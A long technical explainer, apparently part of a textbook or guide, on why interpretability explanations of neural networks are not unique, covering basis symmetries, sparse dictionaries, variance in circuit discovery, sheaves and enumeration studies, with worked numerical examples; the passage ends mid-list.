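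Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its own perpendicular axes. Rotating the residual stream by Q turns W_O W_V into QW_O W_V Qᵀ, which has different entries but the same singular values. A quantity preserved by one symmetry may change under another, so a comparison across several symmetries has to use a quantity that all of them preserve.

Suppose one researcher reports that a head reads the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another reports (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Both pairs span the same plane. For vectors with many components, one can check this by finding perpendicular unit vectors that span each plane, making them the columns of matrices U₁ and U₂, and computing the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂. Here both singular values are 1, so the planes coincide. If the second researcher had reported (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the singular values would be 1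 and 0, so the planes would share only a line. Matching planes make the explanations equivalent only if both claims are about the plane. If one researcher also says that the first direction stands for gender and the second for number, the axes within the plane are part of the explanation.

If two explanations have different invariants, the symmetry cannot account for their disagreement, but equal invariants do not prove that it does. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and one that doubles the second both have singular values 2 and 1, but they are different operations if both descriptions use the same axes. The final step is therefore to find the transformation, apply it to one explanation, and check that the result makes the same predictions as the other about outputs and interventions.

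### The same function, two different ablations

The translation has to include the interventions, which is easy to get wrong. The activation (3, 1) with the readout (1, 1) gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the activation becomes (2√2, −√2) and the readout becomes (√2, 0), which gives 2√2 × √2 + (−√2) × 0 = 4. Any other rotation would also give 4.

Setting the first coordinate to zero has a different effect in each basis. In the original basis, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the readout gives 1. In the turned basis, the activation becomes (0, −√2) and the readout gives 0. A researcher using the original basis would conclude that the first coordinate carries three quarters of the output, while one using the turned basis would conclude that it carries all of it. Both calculations are correct, but they remove different parts of the activation.

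Defining the intervention by a direction fixes the problem. The original first axis has coordinates (1/√2, −1/√2) in the turned basis, and the activation's component along it is 3. Subtracting 3 times that direction leaves (1/√2, 1/√2), and the readout is 1, as in the original basis.

When a dictionary's entries aren't perpendicular, even naming the direction doesn't fully specify an ablation. The two ways of writing (3, 1) given earlier, 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), both include the direction (1, 0). Removing its term leaves (0, 1) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second, so the readout is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. "We ablated this feature" is therefore incomplete without the rest of the dictionary, or at least the exact vector that the researcher subtracted.

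### Whether some axes are special

The choice of basis matters inside an MLP because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0), for which the readout (1, 1) gives 1. In the rotated basis, (1, −1) becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU maps to (0, 0), so the readout gives 0. Rotating the input to a ReLU layer therefore changes the function. Apart from special cases, such as neurons that never activate, the only changes of basis that preserve the function are reordering the neurons and scaling them by positive factors.

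Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training encourages features to line up with its axes. The algebra shows that the neuron axes differ from other axes in what the network computes, but whether features line up with them is an empirical question. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that neurons can be polysemantic (respond to several unrelated things) because perpendicular features don't line up with them. If one feature has direction (1, 1) and another (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. In superposition, by contrast, a layer holds more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

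Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 that individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers, even though no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream to single them out. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) therefore produces a step proportional to (1, 1). In a basis turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2√2, −√2) and the step is proportional to (1, −1), which is (√2, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either basis. Two networks that compute the same function before training can therefore learn different functions if Adam trains them in different coordinates.

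This makes the residual axes special in that they reflect how the network was trained. It doesn't show that each axis stands for a concept, and a rotated copy of the trained network would still give the same outputs.

### The 2026 case for neurons

For several years, researchers mostly treated neurons as poor units of explanation and trained SAEs to find better ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as "neurons", but by that point the final weight matrix has mixed the activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, straight after the nonlinearity.

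They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing a verb that matches its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference for the right verb. They kept the highest-scoring units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from MLP outputs. With a better scoring method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. SAE features gave circuits of similar size and quality.

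The activations and the outputs differ only by one matrix multiplication, so the size of a circuit depends on the basis. Anyone who claims that a behaviour is "sparse", or involves 200 parts, needs to name the basis. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the activations do better because the nonlinearity privileges their axes.

They also traced how a chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. The groups match those earlier researchers found in another model using learned features. This is good evidence that neurons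 can carry recognisable steps of a computation, but it is not evidence against learned features. Other neurons could also matter, since *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found non-overlapping groups that can each flip an answer.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes the much broader argument that researchers misread their main evidence for superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He attributes most other apparent mixtures to neurons branching out during training, as when one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive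 or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

How much these percentages mean depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata says the share varies with how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and whether one counts, for example, related idioms in two languages as one job. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't comparable with the 90%. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata, using newer AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from the same model. This is still a large increase, and it must come from the tools or the criteria because the model is the same.

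IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The worry is reasonable, because a broad enough description can fit almost anything. The V-shape reading is less open to this objection because it makes predictions that can fail. According to the Hindustan Times article, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

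Nanda's other objection in that article is that neurons may matter in combination, which bears on the choice of axes. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) look different neuron by neuron, but a component that reads only the sum of the two neurons' activations gets 4 in both cases. A perfect description of each neuron would not reveal that the difference has no effect on that component. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

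Older results also suggest that the answer varies with the model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change of activation function that raised the share of neurons with a clear, quickly found interpretation from 35% to 60%, though the change may have hidden other features. Neurons now look like a sensible first basis for explaining MLPs, and a baseline that any learned dictionary should have to beat. This argument doesn't apply to the residual stream or to the value vectors inside attention heads, because no comparable nonlinearity fixes the axes there.

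### When sparsity picks out a basis

When the network's function does not determine the axes, an SAE chooses them using sparsity as a criterion. Accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine them, because different dictionaries can give the same reconstruction. If an activation x equals zD, where the rows of D are the dictionary entries and z contains their coefficients, then x also equals (zM⁻¹)(MD) for any invertible matrix M.

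Sparsity can distinguish between rotated bases because a rotation preserves lengths but not zeros. Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 5). Each has one nonzero coordinate along the original axes and two along axes turned by 45 degrees. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the coordinates' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero coordinates, and this penalty is also lower along the original axes. For (3, 0), the sum is 3 along the original axes and about 4.24 along the turned ones. Sparsity leaves the scale and order of the axes open, but SAEs usually fix the scale by giving every dictionary direction a length of 1, and the order doesn't matter.

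Rotating the residual stream would rotate the best dictionary with it, because vector lengths and feature activations would stay the same. The dictionary's axes therefore come from patterns in the data, whereas the neuron axes come from the nonlinearity, so the two bases can differ without either being wrong.

Whether an activation has a unique sparse description depends on how similar the dictionary's entries are. Suppose every entry has length 1, and let μ be the largest absolute dot product between two different entries. If μ is below 1/(2k − 1), no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most k entries. Suppose one did. Subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2k entries that adds up to zero. Let a be the largest absolute value of its coefficients. The other entries, at most 2k − 1 of them, must cancel a along the direction of the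 entry with that coefficient, and each can contribute at most μa. So (2k − 1)μa must be at least a, and μ must be at least 1/(2k − 1), which contradicts the assumption.

For k = 2, the limit is 1/3. The dictionary with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has a μ of about 0.71 after we scale the last entry to length 1, which is why it could describe (3, 1) in two ways. The condition is hard to meet for large dictionaries. The Welch bound implies that 8,000 entries in 1,000 dimensions must have a μ of at least 0.0296, so the guarantee can cover at most 17 active entries, and many SAEs use more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a description beyond the limit may still be unique, but isn't guaranteed to be.

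*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to concepts that occupy several dimensions. If k dictionary entries span the k-dimensional space that contains the concept, and the SAE reconstructs the concept well, an ideal sparse decoder will represent it with those entries. The theorem assumes a fixed dictionary and an ideal decoder, so a trained SAE may still use other entries.

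Guaranteeing that the dictionary itself is unique is harder. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that a dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its entries, under three main conditions. Every data point must be an exact combination of k entries, no point may have a second, equally sparse description, and the data must include enough varied examples of every possible set of k entries. Real activations are unlikely to meet the first condition exactly, and a language model's training text won't contain every combination of features, as the third requires.

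The last condition fails when two features always occur together, because sparsity then cannot separate them. If their amounts vary independently, activations such as (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 5) fill a region of the plane. Each activation needs two entries in the original basis and in many others, so these bases are equally sparse. If the amounts are always equal, a single feature in the direction (1, 1) is sparser than the two original features and replaces them. Curved concepts leave a similar freedom in the choice of basis, which Bhalla and colleagues give as one reason why repeated training runs can produce different dictionaries.

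Even a unique sparse dictionary may not match the directions that the network uses. For example, the sparsest dictionary for the activations (3, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 5) consists of the two original axes. But if every later component reads only the sum of the coordinates, (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same effect, so the network does not use the distinction between the axes.

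## Search for other explanations that fit

Once differences of notation are removed, the remaining explanations disagree about which parts of a network matter or what those parts compute. A circuit search returns one answer and stops, so there often seems to be nothing to compare it with. The easiest way to look for alternatives is to repeat the search after changing something that shouldn't matter. Penalising a new search for reusing parts of the old answer takes more work. Checking every possible circuit is the most thorough method, but it works only in very small systems.

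One system small enough to check by hand computes XOR with four hidden neurons. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of their activations is above 0.5.

| Neuron | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = ReLU(A − B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(B − A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₃ = ReLU(A + B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₄ = ReLU(A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
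| **Weighted sum** | **0** | **2** | **2** | **0** | |

There are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep and which to set to zero, and six of them give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six, h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, are minimal, meaning that they fail if they lose any neuron. The other four add one or more neurons to one of these pairs. The pair h₁ and h₂ carries out the one-alone formula, while h₃ and h₄ carry out a numerical version of the not-both formula. The pairs share no neuron, and each supplies half of the sum in the intact network, so the network runs two algorithms side by side.

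Removing any one of h₁, h₂ or h₃ from the intact network leaves its answers correct. Removing h₄ makes the network wrongly answer 1 on the input 1,1, because h₃ contributes 2 there and nothing cancels it. So the intact network needs h₄, although h₁ and h₂ can do the task without it if h₃ is also removed. A part can be necessary in the whole network but missing from a circuit that works on its own.

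### Rerun the search

A rerun should change only things irrelevant to the explanation, such as the random seed, the names in the prompts or the order in which the search examines components. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with three widely used search methods.

ACDC, the oldest of the three, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge (a connection between components) whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the order in which ACDC examines them is arbitrary. Changing that order, with the threshold fixed, produced circuits averaging 353 edges. The circuits all shared 174 edges and together used 608. These runs replaced the deleted edges' values with values from other inputs. When the values were replaced with zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195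 edges and all shared only 302.

In the small XOR network, the result of a search can depend on the order in which it tries the neurons. Suppose the search tries them one at a time and deletes each one that the network can do the task without. If it starts with h₁ and h₂, it deletes both and ends with h₃ and h₄. If it starts with h₃ and h₄, it ends with h₁ and h₂. If it tries h₄ first and h₃ next, it has to keep h₄ and then deletes h₃, which leaves h₁, h₂ and h₄. All three results pass the test, but the third includes h₄, which is useless once h₃ is gone.

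Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Replacing names such as John and Mary with Alice and Bob changed the circuits EAP found, even though the task stayed the same, and the circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges. These circuits also performed rather poorly on indirect object identification (IOI), so some of the variation may come from bad estimates and be only weak evidence of rival mechanisms.

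Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent from a random start. Chen and colleagues compared the resulting circuits by IoU, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. When the training objective was to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 34%. When the objective covered only the task, the lowest IoU fell to 6.4%, while average accuracy was slightly higher (98.7% against 97.0%). Chen and colleagues regard the 34% as a false appearance of stability caused by the objective. Another reading is that fewer circuits match all the probabilities because that is a stricter standard. Someone who only needs to explain the choice between two names has more alternative circuits to consider.

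*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports finding many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small after changing several search settings at once. It attributes part of this variation to the causal effects of components, which vary widely between inputs even when calculated exactly. Later steps of the search amplify these differences. Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.10, a sample of prompts estimates it with a standard error of 0.02, and the search keeps edges above 0.09. The search will then drop the edge in about three out of ten reruns with new samples. If hundreds of edges lie near the cutoff, the circuits will differ considerably between runs even though the network does the same thing each time.

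Paraphrases are harder to interpret because a new template may change the task slightly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that different templates tend to activate different circuits, and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task is impossible. (It considers variation between samples largely harmless, since extremely poor scores often come from how the score is defined.) *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changes the input statistics while holding the task fixed, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The circuits looked specialised for their own inputs, but their structural differences did not correspond to functional differences.

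Running the circuit found with each template on the other template's prompts can show which of these has happened in a given case. If both circuits pass this cross-test, the difference came from the search or from interchangeable parts. If they fail, they perform different functions, and calling them two explanations of one behaviour would be misleading.

One response to this variation is to keep whatever recurs. *The Parliament in the Model* describes CIRCUS, which repeats discovery with different example sets, thresholds and attribution methods and looks for stable parts. This should remove a lot of noise, but it can also remove real alternatives. A search of the XOR network might return h₁ and h₂ in half the runs and h₃ and h₄ in the other half. No neuron would appear in every run, even though both answers were valid.

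### Penalise overlap with the first answer

Reruns from different seeds tend to find the same parts again. Across nine benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that two ordinary runs on GPT-2 small had an intersection over union (IoU) of 18.5% to 26.4%. One could easily mistake this overlap for convergence on a single mechanism, so they designed a search that avoids what earlier runs found.

It extends DiscoGP, the method of *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024). That paper introduced the term sheaf for a part of a model that preserves the behaviour when it runs in isolation. Circuits often fail to do this because they rely on the values that a search substitutes for the missing parts. In a sheaf search, everything outside the selected edges contributes zero.

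DiscoGP gives each edge e a learnable number lₑ. The function σ turns lₑ into a number between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping the edge. If E is the set of all edges and R is the set that an earlier run selected, the two penalties are

L_sparsity = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(lₑ) over all edges in E

L_overlap = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges in R

and the search minimises

L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap.

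The fidelity term favours sheaves that can do the task. The completeness term favours sheaves whose removal leaves the rest of the network unable to do it. Each λ sets the weight of one term.

Suppose there are ten edges and an earlier run selected three, which the new search would keep with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The overlap penalty is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/10 = 0.18. If the first edge's probability drops to 0 and that of an unused edge other than those three rises from 0 to 0.9, the sparsity penalty stays the same but the overlap penalty falls to 0.09. The search will make that swap if the new edge serves the task about as well.

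For IOI, this method found one sheaf of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt, but the set included only prompts that the full model also gets right. The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either one, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. On the other eight benchmarks, which cover grammar and Python documentation, the paired sheaves had IoUs of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies above 91%. Repeated searches on Pythia-160M found similarly diverse sheaves, although its IOI sheaves were only about 80% accurate.

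The 4.1% overlap between A and B is about twice what random selection would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges in this graph. If A and B were random selections, each edge of A would have a probability of 1,289/32,500 of being in B, so we would expect 1,158 × 1,289/32,500 ≈ 46 shared edges and an IoU of 1.9%. The standard deviation would be between 6 and 7 edges, so the actual overlap is far more than chance would explain, even though the search penalised every shared edge.

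A and B also overlap unusually little. In a separate series of 20 searches with the same kind of penalty, the first two sheaves shared 213 edges, an IoU of 12.9%. The first two ordinary runs shared 292 edges, about 11 times as many as expected by chance.

The overlap looks very different if we compare components and ignore their connections. A uses 68% of the components in the graph and B uses 73%. Their component IoU is 64%, compared with about 54% for random selections of those sizes. A and B therefore run mostly through the same heads and perceptrons but connect them differently. A researcher who published them as lists of heads might well have concluded that they were the same circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues that overlap is meaningless unless researchers state the subgraph reported, the pruning threshold and the level of comparison.

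High overlap between lists of heads isn't good evidence of a shared mechanism either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that most of the heads and perceptrons in each circuit also appeared in all the others. Only a small number of important components were specific to one task.

### Look for a common core

Two rival explanations might differ only in their outer parts and rely on the same centre. Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times with ordinary random starts and 20 times with the overlap penalty.

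| | Ordinary reruns | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per sheaf | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one sheaf | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 sheaves | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in all, divided by edges in any | 0.30% | 0.15% |

They read the last row as evidence that the sheaves don't converge on a core, but the ratio of intersection to union can only fall or stay level as runs are added, because each new sheaf can only add edges to the union and remove them from the intersection. It is again better to compare the overlap with chance. Each sheaf in the penalised series contains about 2.86% of the edges. If those edges were chosen at random, the expected number in all 20 sheaves would be 32,500 × 0.0286²⁰, which is less than 10⁻²⁶, but the actual number is 11. Random sheaves would also have included about 14,300 different edges in total, almost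 twice the actual number. The intersection had already shrunk to 11 edges by the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there for the remaining four.

These 11 edges alone are enough for more than 90% accuracy, so the other 900 or so in each sheaf account for less than ten percentage points. IoU gives these other edges the same weight as the core ones. Two sheaves with the same 11 core edges and 900 different edges each would have an IoU of 11/1,811, or 0.6%, even though they share the edges that account for nearly all of the accuracy. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests in an appendix that the extra edges may be noise and the shared ones may be essentially indispensable, which does not fit well with its main text.

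Chen and colleagues extracted a sheaf of three edges from the 11, and it scores 86.7%. The first edge runs from the input to the first layer's perceptron, the second from that perceptron to the values of head 7 in layer 10 (counting layers and heads from 0), and the third from that head to the output.

The missing edges suggest how so small a sheaf could do the task. Nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so its attention cannot depend on the names in the prompt, and it should attend to all positions about equally. Each mention of a name then has much the same effect. Wang and colleagues class this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of names it attends to. If every mention lowers a name's score by 1, "John" loses 2 and "Mary" loses 1, so "Mary" wins. The algorithm would simply be to prefer the name with fewer mentions. This is an untested inference from the wiring.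 If it is right, the head produces the correct answer in the sheaf but lowers that answer's score in the intact model, where it attends mainly to the correct name, so its success in isolation would be a poor guide to its normal role.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model.

| Core edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
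| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is true of the full model, but it can't be true of the three-edge sheaf run on its own, because cutting any edge there leaves no route from the input to the output. The lower rows are also hard to reconcile with widespread redundancy. With two of the 32,500 edges removed, the model does worse than guessing, preferring the wrong name on more than two thirds of the prompts.

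The table's results are also strange. The edges form a single chain, so cutting one should stop everything that passes along it, and cutting a second should have little further effect on that route. The large drop must therefore involve other routes through the same components, yet it is almost the same for every pair of edges. It would be sensible to repeat this measurement before relying heavily on it.

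Chen and colleagues conclude that even the core of three edges is dispensable, because they found sparse, accurate sheaves without any of the three when they searched ABBA and BABA prompts separately. The repeated name is the second of the two names introduced in ABBA prompts and the first in BABA prompts. Before they separated the prompts, two results had made the edges look like a core. Removing them from the sheaves in the penalised series reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that were not allowed to use them found no sheaf above 80%.

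But separating the prompts makes the task easier. The rule "output the second name" is enough for BABA prompts, and "output the first name" is enough for ABBA prompts. If a sheaf without the core did well on both sets, it would also have solved the mixed task, but the search found no good sheaf of that kind there. The new sheaves therefore most likely work on one order only, and running each on the other set of prompts would show whether they do. On present evidence, different sheaves for mixed IOI vary greatly in their outer edges but share a small core, so the claim that they have no common core is too strong.

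### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect rival circuits. Suppose four edges raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first two edges add 4, and so do the last two. A network with many edges has an enormous number of subsets of edges, so some will have nearly the same total effect. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences between these totals won't change the model's answer.

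For their theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that edges add their contributions to the residual stream, leave out normalisation, and treat each edge's effect on the output as approximately linear over the task's prompts. They consider two sets of edges that overlap little but have nearly equal effects on every prompt. They also assume that the output scores of any pruned circuit stay within δ of the full model's, where δ is less than half the margin by which the model's answer leads. The circuits formed by the two sets therefore both give the full model's answers.

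The conclusion depends mostly on that last assumption. If every pruned circuit literally stays that close to the full model, then every circuit gives the right answers, even one with no edges. Without this assumption, the counting argument shows only that two circuits agree with each other, possibly on wrong answers.

The counting argument also guarantees matching circuits in GPT-2 small only when there are at most 20 measured scores. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and perceptron, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges. There are about 5.8 × 10⁴⁵ ways to keep half of them. If an edge can change one score by at most δ, the total effect of 78 edges lies between −78δ and 78δ, a range the proof divides into 157 bins. For 20 scores there are 157²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴³, combinations of bins, so some circuits must share one. For 21 scores there are more combinations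 than circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees a match. An IOI test produces hundreds of scores. Many circuits may still match, because contributions on similar prompts are similar, but experiments would have to show that GPT-2 small has such circuits.

### Check every possibility in a small system

A penalised search can miss rival explanations, and nobody can check every subset of 32,500 edges, because the number of subsets has nearly 10,000 digits. But a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has only 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so a computer can check all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets one by one.

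Méloux and colleagues trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR and enumerated the candidate explanations in two ways. In the where-then-what approach, they first looked for circuits, which they tested by circuit error, and then interpreted each circuit as logic gates, which they tested by the consistency of the mapping between the two. In the what-then-where approach, they started from a formula and looked for places in the network that could implement it. They tested these places by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the formula's.

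Explanations failed to be unique in four ways. More than one circuit reproduced the same function. A single circuit had more than one consistent interpretation, as with the neuron whose gate depended on the cutoff. More than one algorithm fitted the same network, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place. The problem persisted with larger networks, longer training, added noise or training on several functions together.

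It is easy to see why interpretations multiply. If a neuron has four different activations on the four inputs, there are three places to put a cutoff between them, and each turns the neuron into a different gate. Six such neurons allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations before any test of consistency, even if we ignore swaps of 0 and 1. Most combinations will fail the test, but a small network on four inputs gives the test little to work with. (Interchange tests also depend on which alignment maps one allows, which needs separate treatment.)

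*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, looked for conditions that produce more or fewer equivalent circuits in networks of this type. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as penalising the absolute size of the weights, were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor. With simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with more and more redundant circuits around it.

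That last result shows why a raw count of circuits can mislead. In the XOR network above, six circuits work but only two are minimal. If we add a fifth neuron whose output weight is zero, each of the six works with or without it, so the count doubles to 12 although the network has no new way to compute XOR. This alone would make the count rise somewhat as networks get wider. Reports should therefore count minimal circuits separately from versions padded with unnecessary neurons.

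### Check every subset of a group

Researchers can enumerate candidate explanations in a language model if they first narrow the search to a few components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small single-author study, selected groups of 12 MLP neurons and measured the effect of intervening on each of the 4,096 subsets of every group.

Its main experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer, the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, the experiment overwrote the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on the question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

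Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between the scores of the correct and intermediate answers. Pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. The cutoff of 4 was chosen by looking at the Qwen results, so the exact split deserves little weight, but simple arithmetic predicts the trend. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any 5 neurons change the answer, so two separate sets of 5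 can each do it. If the margin is 4, it takes 9 neurons, and any two sets of 9 must overlap. Whether the neurons' effect looks replaceable or unique can therefore depend on the margin, even when the neurons are the same.

These subsets are sufficient to change the behaviour, whereas a sheaf is sufficient to produce it. Two separate subsets that each change an answer may therefore belong to a single mechanism, just as breaking either of two links breaks the same chain. The study also identified the separate pairs by their margins and did not check them by generating text. The four-neuron subsets that it did check for Qwen on the *Lion King* question all contained the same two neurons.

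Another experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass several tests without being specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two capitals, as in "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effect also held for paraphrases and ten new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions did almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. Their median deviation was 0.12, compared with a median size of 2.53. The answer depended on the presence of a nearly constant signal, and the study found no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris.

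An explanation that assigns these neurons to the mechanism for recalling capitals would pass a zero-ablation test but fail a resampling test. The study therefore recommends replacing a selected group's values with values from other inputs, as well as comparing the group with random neurons. In the two-step questions, substituting values from other questions did disrupt the answer, so those groups were more closely tied to content, though part of their effect did not depend on the matching intermediate answer.

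### Tell alternatives from backups

When two circuits both pass, the weaker parts of the standard are the first thing to check. IOI accuracy measures only whether "Mary" scores higher than "John", so a circuit that gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, with the rest on other words, still counts as fully accurate. Scoring both circuits on their whole output distribution, on new prompts and with more than one kind of ablation will eliminate circuits that passed only because the test was lenient. It will also eliminate circuits that fitted noise in one sample, since they should do worse on the next.

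If two circuits survive, one of them may be a backup that can do the job but doesn't normally do it in the intact model, like the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a related response, the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the removal of an important head or layer.

A search can mistake a backup that activates only after an ablation for a circuit that the intact network uses. Suppose neurons p and q each compute XOR, b = ReLU(q − p), and the output is p + b. When the answer is 1, p and q are both 1, so b is 0 and p supplies the whole output. If we then set p to 0, b becomes 1 and the output stays correct. A search that keeps q and b and sets p to 0 will report a perfect second circuit, although b never activates in the intact network. In the four-neuron network at the start of this section, by contrast, h₁ and h₂ have the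 same activations whether or not h₃ and h₄ are set to 0.

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backups because all of them are active in normal operation. The scores can't establish this, because they come from runs in which everything outside the sheaf is set to zero, and that would also activate a backup. Comparing the values B's edges carry in an intact run with those they carry when B runs alone would give better evidence. If the values are similar, B is a working part of the model rather than a backup.

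Removing A from the full model reduces accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. One possible reason is that B needs the 96 edges it shares with A, especially if they include the three-edge core. Another is interference, as when h₃ without h₄ spoils the answer that h₁ and h₂ would give by themselves. One could test this by removing only the 1,062 edges that belong to A and not to B. If the model still chose the right name, B could produce the behaviour with the rest of the network running, and an auditor who had removed those edges would not have removed the behaviour. If the model failed, B would be an alternative to A only when run without the rest of the network.

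## Test rival algorithms with interventions

Two researchers can agree on which parts of a network produce a behaviour and still disagree about the algorithm those parts carry out. Interventions can often settle this disagreement, and causal abstraction is the usual framework for them. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables affects its output in the same way that changing the matching activations affects the network's output.

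### Make the same swap on both sides

The test takes four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm, written as a causal graph with at least one variable between the input and the output.
2. Choose an alignment map.
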